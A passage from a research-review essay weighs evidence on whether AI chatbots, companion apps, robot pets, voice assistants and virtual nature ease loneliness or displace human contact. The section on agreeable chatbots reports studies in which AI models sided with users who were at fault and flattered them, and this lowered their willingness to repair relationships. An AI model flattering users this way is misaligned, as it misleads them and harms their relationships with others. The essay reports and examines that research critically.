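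Each kind of study also has its own bias. Short experiments may favor chatbots because the chatbot is new and because people who rate their loneliness before and after a chat can guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues partly addressed this in a further experiment by asking about loneliness only afterwards, and they still found a benefit. Studies of people who choose their own level of use make chatbots look worse than they are, because lonely people turn to chatbots more, as Folk and Dunn found.

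The studies probably disagree mainly because they ask about different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt at that moment, while the longer studies mostly asked how lonely they had been in general, so both results can be true. Dunn said that chatbots that "make you feel good in the moment" aren't necessarily great over the long term.

A rough calculation shows how a long study could miss a real benefit. In the week-long experiment, each chat reduced loneliness by 5.9 points. Nobody knows how long this lasted, but if it lasted for two of a person's sixteen waking hours, their average loneliness over the day would fall by about 0.7 points, or 0.025 SD. Even the Kirk trial, the most precise of these studies, could not have detected an effect that small.

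A hedonist would still count those two hours. If the nurse would otherwise have spent them brooding, fifteen minutes of typing is little effort to spare her that. But if the habit also made her 0.7 points lonelier all day, perhaps because she rang her friends slightly less often, the benefit would be completely cancelled. None of these studies could have detected that increase in loneliness either.

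## Whether AI use displaces human contact

A chatbot could make the nurse lonelier by taking the place of people, even if it never gives her bad advice. Researchers call this displacement, meaning that time spent with a machine reduces the time or attention people give to human contact, or the satisfaction they get from it. She might spend an hour typing to ChatGPT that she would otherwise have spent with a friend. She might ask it how to word a complaint instead of asking a colleague, and miss the chat that would have followed. Or she might see her friends as often as before but enjoy their company less, because she has got used to instant sympathy.

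These mechanisms would affect different people. Only fairly heavy users could lose much time with friends, since five minutes a day with a chatbot takes little away. Someone who has never confided in a chatbot could still lose dozens of small exchanges with colleagues and relatives. And if people see their friends as often but enjoy it less, a researcher who counts hours or friends will miss the change.

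### What happened when people gave up AI

The best test of displacement so far is an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who had 625 American ChatGPT users give up AI assistants in early summer 2026. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in the treatment group and for one day in the control group. The researchers included the one-day block so that both groups would feel they were in the same sort of experiment and would have less reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

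Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of the participants, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD |
| In-person contact | +0.18 SD |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 SD |
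| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 SD (not significant) |
| Time spent working | −0.05 SD (not significant) |
| Mood | No significant change |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | −0.16 SD |

The estimated effect on loneliness is small, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. The change in contact seems more informative. In daily reports, the gap between the groups in how many people they talked to grew over the two weeks. It should have narrowed if people had turned to others only while they were looking for a way to replace the missing tool.

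All of these outcomes are self-reported, and participants knew whether they had been asked to give up ChatGPT. One result suggests that this could have biased their answers. At the follow-up, the two-week group said they were using AI much less than the control group, by 0.43 SD. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The two-week group may have cut down on other assistants, or the sample may have been too small to show a difference. They may also have reported the change they felt they should have made, in which case their answers about loneliness and friends could be biased in the same way.

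The participants were also unusual. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people and invited 1,250, all of whom used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded people who depend on AI too much to give it up for that amount. They might benefit more than average from a break because AI has displaced more of their human contact, or they might be miserable without it.

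Dropout could also have biased the results. In the two-week group, 86% completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74% of the control group, who had much less money at stake. By the follow-up, these shares had fallen to 76% and 66%. If the controls who left had the busiest social lives, those who remained would be lonelier on average, and the comparison would overstate the benefit of the break. Reweighting the end-of-break results to allow for dropouts gave similar estimates, but reweighting corrects only for measured differences. Nearly a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI at some point during them, which probably made the effect of a real break look smaller.

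### Asking a chatbot instead of a person

The people who spent the most time on AI each day didn't gain the most from stopping, as they should have if AI had displaced human contact mainly by using up time. Stopping reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. This fits with the idea that people gradually get into the habit of taking their questions to a machine, although early adopters may differ from other people in ways unrelated to habit.

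Some participants described this. In 7.7% of the written answers about how their social lives had changed, or about 20 people, participants said they had turned to others for something they would normally have got from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. For them to account for the whole average effect, each would have had to become about 1.3 SD less lonely, which is hard to believe from such small changes. Others will have done the same without mentioning it, but redirected requests for help are probably only part of the explanation. A larger group, 18.8%, said they had sought out more company or longer conversations, and 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. Another 42% noticed little or no change.

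Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, looked at requests for help more directly. They asked 248 American office workers to imagine doing various tasks, with or without AI, and to rate how far they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. Ratings were 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale when they imagined using AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, and was small and not statistically significant for looking up facts or seeking a colleague's reassurance about their work. One participant said they would still value a colleague's help but "need it less".

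People who imagined using AI in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see it, were 0.31 points more willing to ask for feedback than people who imagined using it privately. If the two kinds of scenario were equally common, willingness was less than 0.1 points lower with open use than with no AI use, and about 0.4 points lower with private use. These are intentions about imaginary colleagues, and people often fail to ask for help they meant to ask for.

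Employees sometimes benefit when coworkers take their questions to AI instead because, as Chow and colleagues point out, helping others takes time and exhausts some people. A ward sister who has already explained the holiday form four times that week may be glad that a nurse asked ChatGPT. But Zhao and colleagues cite research in which even brief exchanges with strangers improved people's mood and sense of belonging, so even a routine question about a form may have social benefits.

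Practical questions can also lead to personal ones. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people mostly come to rely on chatbots for emotional support by accident. Someone might ask for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague it is addressed to, get a kind reply, and go to the chatbot first next time.

The main evidence offered for displacement comes from the 28-day OpenAI and MIT trial. Among people assigned to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3%, and the preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6%. Neither preference changed much among those assigned impersonal topics. Because topics were assigned at random, the conversations themselves are a likely cause of the shift. But a person can report this change in preference because ChatGPT handled personal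 issues better than she expected, and still talk to friends and family as often as before.

### A year on Character.AI

The experiments above lasted a month at most. Zhang and colleagues followed users of Character.AI for about a year, though only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey. Most of those who used chatbots intensively at the start still did at the second survey. People who used them more at the second survey had slightly lower well-being, which the researchers attribute mainly to less in-person contact.

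They reached this conclusion through a mediation analysis, which divides an association into a part that runs through some third variable and a part that doesn't. Let $X$ be how intensively someone uses chatbots, $H$ the time she spends with people in person, and $W$ her well-being. The model estimates

$$H = dX + \dots, \qquad W = bH + c'X + \dots$$

where the dots stand for other variables, such as age and, in the second equation, well-being a year earlier. The part of the association that runs through human contact is $d \times b$, and the rest is $c'$. With the estimates from the study, in standard deviations,

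$$d \times b \approx -0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02, \qquad c' = -0.06$$

A user whose intensity of use was one SD above average had well-being about 0.02 SD lower through reduced contact and 0.06 SD lower for other reasons. On these figures, reduced contact explains less than a third of the association. The conclusion that it was the main explanation seems to rest on the 0.02 being statistically significant while the 0.06 narrowly isn't. But missing significance doesn't mean the 0.06 is zero, and the best guess is still that most of the association has some other explanation.

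The analysis also doesn't show that chatbots caused any loss of contact. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they don't know whether anybody's contact had fallen. The same correlations would appear if unhappy people stayed at home and talked to chatbots because they were at home. A common cause, such as a move to night shifts, would produce them too.

Two further details weaken the causal reading. Only one of the seven questions measuring intensity was about time. Others asked, for example, whether people would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared, so the study partly shows that people who are attached to chatbots see others less. And when the researchers replaced people's current use with a simulated mixture of current and earlier use, the link with well-being weakened as they gave earlier use more weight. We would expect this if low mood and heavy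 use simply rise and fall together, but also if only recent use does harm.

Fang and colleagues avoided one of these problems in the OpenAI and MIT trial by asking about socialising at both the start and the end. People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer each day ended up socialising slightly less than others who had started at the same level. This is better evidence that something changed during the month, but a common cause, such as friends going away for a week, could still have led people both to use ChatGPT more and to socialise less.

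### How agreeable chatbots affect relationships

A chatbot might also damage a relationship that its user still has plenty of time for. Suppose the nurse has snapped at a friend and asks a chatbot whether she was in the wrong. A sycophantic chatbot will probably assure her that she was right to stand up for herself.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 accounts of personal disputes from a Reddit forum. Readers had judged the writer to be at fault in all of them. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

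They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how answers on seven-point scales differed between people who got the sycophantic version and people who got a non-sycophantic one.

| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
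|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. One reason for the effect may be that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, and that person's point of view even less often. The researchers only asked people straight after the chat what they would do, and many probably apologised the next day.

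Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report a result that seems to conflict with this. In an extra study of 1,099 people, a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party more, or consider that party's perspective less, than a neutral one did. The two studies probably differ largely because they compared flattery with different things. The neutral chatbot took no side, whereas in the imagined disputes Cheng and colleagues used a reply that agreed with the readers who had found the writer at fault. That frank reply may have made people more contrite, which would explain part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found. This hardly matters for the nurse if she would otherwise talk to a frank friend.

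The five main studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 3,075 participants, are about what people come to expect of each other. People said they wanted emotional support and reassurance much more from those close to them than from AI. But when they discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic chatbot, they rated it 0.54 SD higher than a neutral one on emotional support and 0.73 SD higher on building their self-esteem, though no higher on giving information. In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots and then imagined taking it to someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

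The fourth study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had twelve conversations with a chatbot that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the rest were not given a chatbot. The topics were mostly questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreeing with such plans can do the most harm.

People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They didn't spend less time with others or feel significantly less understood by the people in their lives. But they felt better understood by humans than by the AI by only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 points for people with the neutral chatbot. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, although the researchers did not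 randomise it directly, so it could be a by-product of something else about the conversations.

The people without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so there is no week-by-week comparison with them. The result therefore shows that a flattering chatbot left people less satisfied than a neutral one, but not that either left them less satisfied than having none. The measure was exploratory, though the researchers had registered it in advance.

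In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without being told which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

A defender of AI companions could fairly argue that a chatbot that understood the nurse well would raise her standards for friends, and that this is sometimes good. If she noticed that her friends interrupt her and change the subject, she might ask them to listen or find friends who do. But the sycophantic chatbot differed from the neutral one only in how readily it agreed with people, and anyone who judges friends by that standard will rate them lower for disagreeing honestly.

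### Why the studies point to different mechanisms

Two of these studies suggest that people with more AI in their lives have less human contact, and one suggests that they have as much contact but enjoy it less.

| Study | What it compared | Contact with people | Satisfaction with contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI and one day without it | Higher without AI (0.18 SD) | Higher without AI (0.14 SD, not significant) |
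| Zhang and colleagues | Heavier and lighter users | Lower among heavier users (0.17 SD for each SD of use) | Not measured separately |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A sycophantic chatbot and a neutral one | No significant difference | Lower with the sycophantic one (0.20 SD) |

These results are compatible. Both groups in the Ibrahim study had the same number of conversations with a chatbot, so any time those conversations took away from friends would be about the same in each group and would not appear in the comparison. The study could detect only the effect of agreement. The trial by Kirk and colleagues could likewise detect only the effect of warmth. Warmth made no significant difference to social health, a score based partly on standard questions about contact with family and friends.

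Giving up AI altogether removes every mechanism at once, so the deactivation experiment can't easily separate them. In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues tested whether people's social lives halfway through the break predicted how lonely they were at the end. Greater satisfaction with social contact accounted for a 0.054 SD reduction in loneliness, and more time spent socialising for 0.025 SD. Both figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that even in this experiment, how people felt about their social contact mattered at least as much as how much of it they had.

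The mechanisms could also reinforce each other. Someone who finds her friends slightly less rewarding may call them less often, leaving her more evenings for the chatbot. Three weeks is too short to detect this, and a year of surveys can't show whether friendships faded for this reason or another.

### Whether AI use ever increases contact

AI could in principle give people more time for each other. If ChatGPT cuts a nurse's paperwork from an hour to ten minutes, she could spend the other fifty with friends. If people used AI this way, those who gave it up should have worked longer and socialised less. In the deactivation experiment, however, working time didn't change detectably, and people spent more time with others. These users therefore don't seem to have been spending any time AI had saved them with other people. They may have used it to get more work done, which the study's measure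 of working hours would not capture.

Talking to a chatbot might instead make people want company. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, Replika users temporarily felt a stronger need for company than people who played word games (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after one week). That could mean the chats made them want more conversation or left them unsatisfied. The stronger need didn't lead to any measurable improvement in their relationships.

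Chow and colleagues cite similar evidence from workplaces, where employees who often used AI were lonelier, but also felt a greater need to belong and helped their colleagues more. If that is right, some people notice what they are missing and make up for it, which would limit displacement. It would still be odd to count this as a benefit of AI, since these people would be responding to a lack of human contact.

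AI may also increase human contact for some people, which averages can hide. After two weeks without AI, 8.8% of participants described their social interactions as worse or mixed. A shy person who uses AI to rehearse asking a classmate to lunch may end up having lunch with him. None of these trials assigned people to rehearse conversations and then checked whether the conversations took place. This is worth checking because, in the third study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had talked a problem through with an agreeable chatbot felt less need to talk about it with anyone else.

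## Whether people with few alternatives benefit

The defence of AI companions for people who cannot get human company includes the factual claim that a companion leaves someone like the bedbound man better off than having nothing. People who would allow him a companion but worry about the shy student using one often also believe that those with the least human contact gain the most. This stronger claim could be false even if the first is true, because isolated people might benefit, but less than others do.

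To test either claim, researchers have to decide who counts as having few alternatives. They usually measure isolation, which is how little contact someone has, or loneliness, which is a feeling. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a British study of about 4,500 people who were either isolated or lonely, of whom only around 9% were both. So a trial that recruits people who live alone will include many who aren't lonely. And neither measure shows whether someone could find company by trying, which is what the defence is about.

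### Character.AI users with few close ties

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger claim most directly in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chats containing 464,687 messages in total. Participants answered six questions about well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging, and reported how many people they were close to.

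About 133 participants (11.8%) gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbot. People with fewer close ties were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason and more willing to tell chatbots private things, but they didn't use chatbots more intensively overall.

People who came mainly for companionship had lower well-being than those who came mainly for other reasons, such as entertainment. The difference was 0.48, with an uncertainty range of 0.25 to 0.70. The paper calls this a standardised coefficient, but its other figures suggest it is in questionnaire points, so it isn't directly comparable with effects in standard deviations. For comparison, single people scored lower than other users by almost the same amount.

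The gap was wider among people who used chatbots intensively and among people who disclosed more. In an early version of the paper, each extra SD of intensity went with well-being 0.29 higher among people who used the app for other purposes. Among companionship users, that difference was 0.30 lower, or about zero. So the gap widened with intensity because people who used the app heavily for other purposes reported being happier, while heavy companionship users were about as well off as light ones. Each extra SD of willingness to disclose, however, went with well-being about 0.31 lower among companionship users.

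Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the gap depended on how many close ties people had. They identified companionship in three ways and got the same result each time.

| How the researchers identified companionship | Gap in well-being, average network | Change in the gap for each SD more close ties |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for using the app | −0.22 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| User's description of the chatbot | −0.14 | +0.01 (not significant) |
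| Share of companionship in donated chats | −0.27 | −0.02 (not significant) |

The gap should have been smaller or reversed among people with few ties if companions helped isolated people most, and larger if companions hurt them most. The study found neither pattern, although with 133 people in the main group it could have missed a small difference.

Stanford's own account is gloomier. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), intense use among people with smaller networks was correlated with poor well-being. People with few close ties did report lower well-being, but they did so however much they used chatbots, and the heavy users among them were better off than the light ones. The paper's estimates for intensity $I$ and network size $N$, both in SDs from the average, give a predicted difference in well-being of

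$$W = 0.24\,I + 0.51\,N - 0.11\,I N$$

The table applies this to people one SD above or below the average on each.

| | Light user | Heavy user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few close ties | −0.86 | −0.16 | +0.70 |
| Many close ties | +0.38 | +0.64 | +0.26 |

The difference in well-being between people with few and many close ties was smaller among heavy users because heavy users with few ties reported much higher well-being than light users with few ties. Heavy users with many friends were the happiest people in the table. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship, which is one way to read the −0.11, but the pattern is closer to what a defender of companions would predict.

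I don't think this is strong evidence for the defender either. The intensity scale includes a question about being proud to tell people that you use chatbots, and cheerful people may be prouder of most things they do. Among people who donated their chats, intensity had no significant link with well-being.

A more basic limit is that everyone surveyed used Character.AI, so the study compares people who used it for company with people who used it for fun. It can't show how isolated people with an AI companion compare with isolated people without one, which is what the bedbound man needs to know.

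### Whether unhappiness comes first

Unhappy people may seek out AI companions, so companionship users could score lower on well-being than other users even if the companions help them. For example, if companionship users started 0.68 points below other users and a companion raised their well-being by 0.2 points, they would still score 0.48 points below.

Several details of the study fit this explanation. People with fewer close ties were more likely to come for companionship, and they had lower well-being anyway. When the researchers accounted for network size, the well-being gap for companionship users was 0.22 instead of 0.47 (the figure in the early version). But the model with network size also left out intensity, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

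The link between disclosure and lower well-being is probably the easiest to explain this way. The journal's supplement, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), lists bereavement, abuse, suicidal thoughts and having nobody to support them as what people disclosed in the most personal messages. Someone whose mother has just died has more to confide than someone who had an ordinary week, and she would report lower well-being whether or not she told a chatbot.

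Zhang and colleagues accept that they can't rule out reverse causation, and their one-year follow-up of Character.AI users doesn't resolve the question. Folk and Dunn's surveys gave firmer evidence for isolation leading to chatbot use than for the reverse. Even if unhappy people seek out companions, they could then become unhappier because of them. Some users in the Stanford survey blamed chatbots for social withdrawal and emotional dependence, while many others credited them with easing loneliness.

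### Robots and loneliness in later life

Randomised trials avoid this problem. Many of the trials with people who have few alternatives involve older people. The machines used in these trials are mostly robot pets, small talking robots and voice assistants, which are much less capable than current chatbots.

Three recent reviews combine the results for loneliness. *Digital bridges to social connection* covers four studies that compared robots with no treatment. *Wired for companionship* covers 19 studies of social robots, only eight of which had a control group. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* covers ten studies in which older people without cognitive impairment used talking machines, some of which had robot bodies. Negative numbers mean people became less lonely.

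| Product | Studies | Compared with | Effect on loneliness (SD) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pets | 2 | No treatment | −1.17 | −2.24 to −0.11 |
| Conversational robots | 2 | No treatment | −0.08 | −0.64 to +0.48 |
| Social robots | 8 | A control group | −0.88 | About −1.7 to almost zero |
| Conversational agents | 10 | The same people beforehand | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The two largest effects are imprecise estimates. As the last column shows, both are compatible with a robot that nearly eliminates loneliness and with one that barely affects it.

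The figure for conversational agents is much more precise, but it measures change in the same people over time. People tend to join a loneliness study when they feel particularly lonely, and many would have felt better a few weeks later anyway, as the control group did in the week-long chatbot experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

The two controlled studies of conversational robots come closest to testing whether a talking machine is better than nothing, and they found no clear benefit. One of them involved younger people with mental health problems. The studies' margin of error also includes −0.35, so they don't contradict the more favourable review, but they are too small to confirm it.

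### What robot pets do for people with dementia

Researchers have run larger trials in dementia care, often with PARO, a robot baby seal that people hold and stroke. They mostly tested whether the robot calms people. Two reviews pool the results, and their findings seem at first to conflict. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) included 15 studies with 705 participants. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) included 34 reports of randomised trials, some with children or stroke patients. In the table, positive numbers favour the robot.

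| Outcome | Fan and colleagues (SD) | Kim and Jeon (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Agitation | 0.36 (significant) | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.44 (significant) |
| Depression | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Quality of life | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.15 (not significant) |

The two reviews' estimates for agitation are nearly the same, and Kim and Jeon's is not significant largely because they used a stricter method to pool a handful of trials. "Neuropsychiatric symptoms" is a broad category that includes delusions, anxiety and apathy, and Kim and Jeon also included results from agitation and anxiety scales, which probably explains much of their higher figure. Both reviews suggest that robots calm people with dementia a little, but neither finds clear evidence that robots reduce depression or improve these people's lives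 overall.

Even the evidence for a calming effect is weak. Kim and Jeon's one significant result came from six trials, and for five of them, removing that trial alone made the result non-significant. The paper on one of these trials shows positive changes in the robot group's anxiety and depression scores in its table and describes them as increases in its abstract, but concludes that the robot reduced anxiety. Kim and Jeon assumed that the conclusion was right. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for everything else.

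The pooled outcomes didn't include loneliness. A woman who stops shouting in the afternoons after stroking a robot seal may well be better off, but we can't infer that she feels less alone.

### Who else is in the room

In many of these trials, a staff member sat with the residents and encouraged them to use the robot. Kim and Jeon noticed that the larger effects came from structured sessions with this kind of support. Only two of the 34 reports concerned people at home or in the community, and the effects there were smaller and less consistent. Kim and Jeon hadn't planned this comparison, and the home and care-home trials differed in other ways.

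*How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* describes a large Australian trial in which residents spent time with PARO, without staff joining in, for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. Other residents got either a plush toy that looked the same or their usual care. Agitation was 1.89 points lower with PARO than with usual care on a standard questionnaire, but the margin of error ranged from 5.81 points lower to 2.02 points higher.

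A smaller trial, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, assigned six group homes to sessions once or three times a week for a month. Among the 85 residents, symptoms didn't differ significantly between the two schedules, though the trend favoured more sessions. Carers' reported burden fell significantly with three sessions a week, which could also help residents, since exhausted carers are worse company. But every home had the robot, so the trial didn't test whether it was better than no robot. The carers also knew how often their residents were using it, which may have affected the burden they reported.

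If robots do work better with staff present, part of the benefit may come from the staff's company. Researchers can't separate that from the robot's own effect if the control group gets only its usual care. This matters for the better-than-nothing argument, because a robot that helps only when a carer sits beside it is of little use to someone who lacks carers. Kim and Jeon conclude that robots should add to human care, not replace it.

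Kim and Jeon pooled five trials, with 151 autistic children in total, in which humanoid robots helped children practise skills such as gestures and eye contact. The average effect was 0.45 SD, but the margin of error ran from −0.52 to 1.42, which includes zero. In one trial, eye contact improved about as much with a robot as with a therapist, but the trial had only 15 children, too few to show that the two were equally good. It is also unclear whether skills practised with a robot carry over to people. These sessions were therapy, so they are very weak evidence about whether an autistic adult would benefit from an AI companion.

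### A voice assistant that rings the family

In *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024) studied people who had more control over their days. They gave an Amazon Alexa device to 34 people aged 50 to 98 who lived alone in independent living facilities in the United States. For three months, participants were to use it for at least half an hour a day, following a routine of greetings, music, jokes, riddles, meditation and calls to people they already knew.

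Average loneliness fell from 1.85 to 1.65 on a four-point scale, equivalent to a fall from 37 to 33 on the 20-to-80 version of the same questionnaire, or about a third of a standard deviation. Participants also felt slightly better supported by others. Loneliness fell by a median of 0.45 points among those whose device had a screen, compared with 0.15 among those with audio only.

Jones and colleagues suggest that people take in more when they can both see and hear something. A simpler possibility is that a screen lets people see their relatives. Jones told Bennett about a participant, Richard, who video-called his niece and found her driving a combine harvester. He hadn't seen her in a long time, and "his face lit up". If most of the benefit came from calls like this, the device helped by connecting people, as a telephone does, rather than by being company itself.

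We can't tell from the study whether they did. Everyone had the same mixed routine, in which music was the most common activity. The study also had no group without a device, and the researchers collected data just after many places had relaxed pandemic restrictions, when older people might have become less lonely anyway. The comparison between screens and audio is somewhat better because the researchers assigned the devices at random, but they did so by facility, so a livelier facility could account for the difference.

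*Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a trial in and around Tokyo that mixed machine and human company even more closely. The trial recruited 73 people aged 65 or over who lived alone and felt lonely, and randomly gave some of them a small humanoid robot for four weeks. The robot reminded them of daily tasks and helped them talk with family members or human operators. This trial did have a control group, but any benefit could have come from talking with people rather than from the robot itself.

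### Why the results point in different directions

Supervised devices that link isolated people to others may be good for them, while open-ended apps that they use alone may be bad for them. A study led by Aalto University and covering two years, described in HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, also fits this pattern. It found that seeking emotional support from a companion can pull users away from important human relationships.

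The pattern makes sense, and I suspect it is partly right. Richard's Alexa made it easier to reach his niece, whereas a Character.AI boyfriend doesn't put its user in touch with anyone. But almost no studies have included both kinds of product. The favourable results come largely from older people whom researchers recruited, trained and checked on, and the unfavourable ones from younger people who had chosen an app for themselves. Some of the benefit to the older people may have come from the researchers' company.

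The methods would also tend to produce this pattern even if the products were equally good, since before-and-after studies of a device tend to overstate its benefits and surveys of people who sought out companions tend to understate them. We would learn much more from a trial that gave isolated people two versions of the same chatbot, one that regularly suggested ringing a relative and one that didn't.

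### The missing comparison

None of these studies randomly assigned isolated people to an AI companion, regular human contact or neither, and then followed them for many months. Li's experiment with new university students came closest, since it compared a chatbot, a human texting partner and a journal. But the experiment lasted two weeks, and the students were surrounded by potential friends.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

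$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each. For a difference of 0.2 SD, that is 400 per group, or 1,200 for all three. If a third of them dropped out, the researchers would have to start with 1,800. Kirk and colleagues recruited almost twice as many British adults for their trials, although people who rarely leave home are harder to find.

To test whether isolated people gain the most, the researchers would need to give either a companion or nothing to both isolated and well-connected people, then compare the companion's effects on the two. Detecting a 0.2 SD difference between those effects takes about 800 people in each of the four groups, or 3,200 in total.

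Volunteers could provide the human contact by ringing participants twice a week. The researchers should record visits, calls and new friendships as well as loneliness, because the defence also assumes that a companion doesn't make people less likely to find company later. The bedbound man would learn most from comparing a companion with nothing, since nobody is offering to ring him. His council could pay for either a companion or volunteers' calls, so it should be more interested in how those two compare.

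## Virtual nature, virtual travel and AI-made video as substitutes for activity

The bedbound man misses going out as well as company. He used to walk in a wood near his house, and a headset could show him a wood every afternoon. We can't judge from the findings about chatbots whether that would be a good substitute, because a walk benefits people in several ways that don't depend on anybody caring about them.

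### What a walk gives besides the view

Suppose the nurse spends Sunday morning walking up a wooded hill with a friend and the friend's dog. The trees and birdsong calm her after a week of shifts. She also gets two hours of exercise, a long conversation, some map-reading practice and the satisfaction of reaching the top, and the dog gets its walk. The table compares the walk with watching a film of the same wood through a headset, and with a more elaborate simulation.

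| What the walk gives her | Headset on the sofa | More elaborate simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sights and sounds | Yes | Yes |
| Exercise | No | Yes, on a treadmill |
| Skill | No | Some, if she has to find her own way |
| Achievement | No | Some, if the route is hard enough that she could fail |
| Her friend's company | No | Partly, if the friend joins online |
| Effects on the world | No | No, the dog still needs a walk |

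An artificial setting can still provide real activity. Exercise on a treadmill is real exercise, and someone who learns chess from a computer can really play chess. Critics of AI companions think contact is different, because a chatbot can't care about its user however good it gets. *Immersive virtual reality for older adults with mild cognitive impairment*, a review of studies from 2019 to 2025, describes programmes that combined virtual reality with physical training and improved older people's balance and mobility more than the control activities did. Nozick's objection that people want to do things, and not just experience doing them, has little force against a simulation in which they do them.

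Browning, Shipley and colleagues (2020), in *An Actual Natural Setting Improves Mood Better Than Its Virtual Counterpart*, distinguish three ways in which nature benefits health: it gets people away from noise, heat and pollution, it helps them recover from stress and tired attention, and it gives them a place to exercise and meet others. They think simulations of nature work mainly by helping people recover, since the vast majority are passive and built for one person.

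### Mood and stress

Browning and colleagues pooled six small experiments that compared a natural setting with a simulation of the same place or a very similar one. Participants were 24 on average, and each exposure lasted 5 to 40 minutes. Positive mood rose outdoors but not in the simulations, and the difference between the two was large, at 0.87 SD (margin of error 0.54 to 1.20). Negative mood tended to fall in both settings, with no significant difference between them.

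Digital nature reduced stress about as much as actual nature did when Fan and Baharum (2024) pooled ten articles with 886 participants in *The effects of digital nature and actual nature on stress reduction*. The difference was 0.01 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.15 SD either way.

These results are compatible because the first comes from a questionnaire that counts feeling alert, active and enthusiastic as positive mood. A headset that left someone pleasantly drowsy would therefore lower their score. A filmed wood may calm people about as well as a real one but invigorate them less. Some simulations were also unpleasant. In one of Browning's six experiments, 19 of 26 people reported cybersickness, which resembles motion sickness.

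Stress might have fallen equally in both settings because everyone was resting. *Psychophysiological recovery from viewing nature and urban settings* (Van den Berg, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of whether the scenery matters. Ten research teams showed 959 people a stressful ten-minute video, followed by a video of a forest, a stream or one of four urban scenes. People who watched nature recovered better psychologically, but the results for bodily measures were mixed.

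In a less encouraging randomised study, *Brief virtual nature exposure and acute stress*, participants said afterwards that virtual nature had helped them prepare for and recover from a stressful task, but their stress responses didn't differ significantly from those of people who had seen a virtual indoor room. The study couldn't rule out a small benefit, but participants may have overestimated how much the simulation helped, as some Replika users seem to have done with their chatbot.

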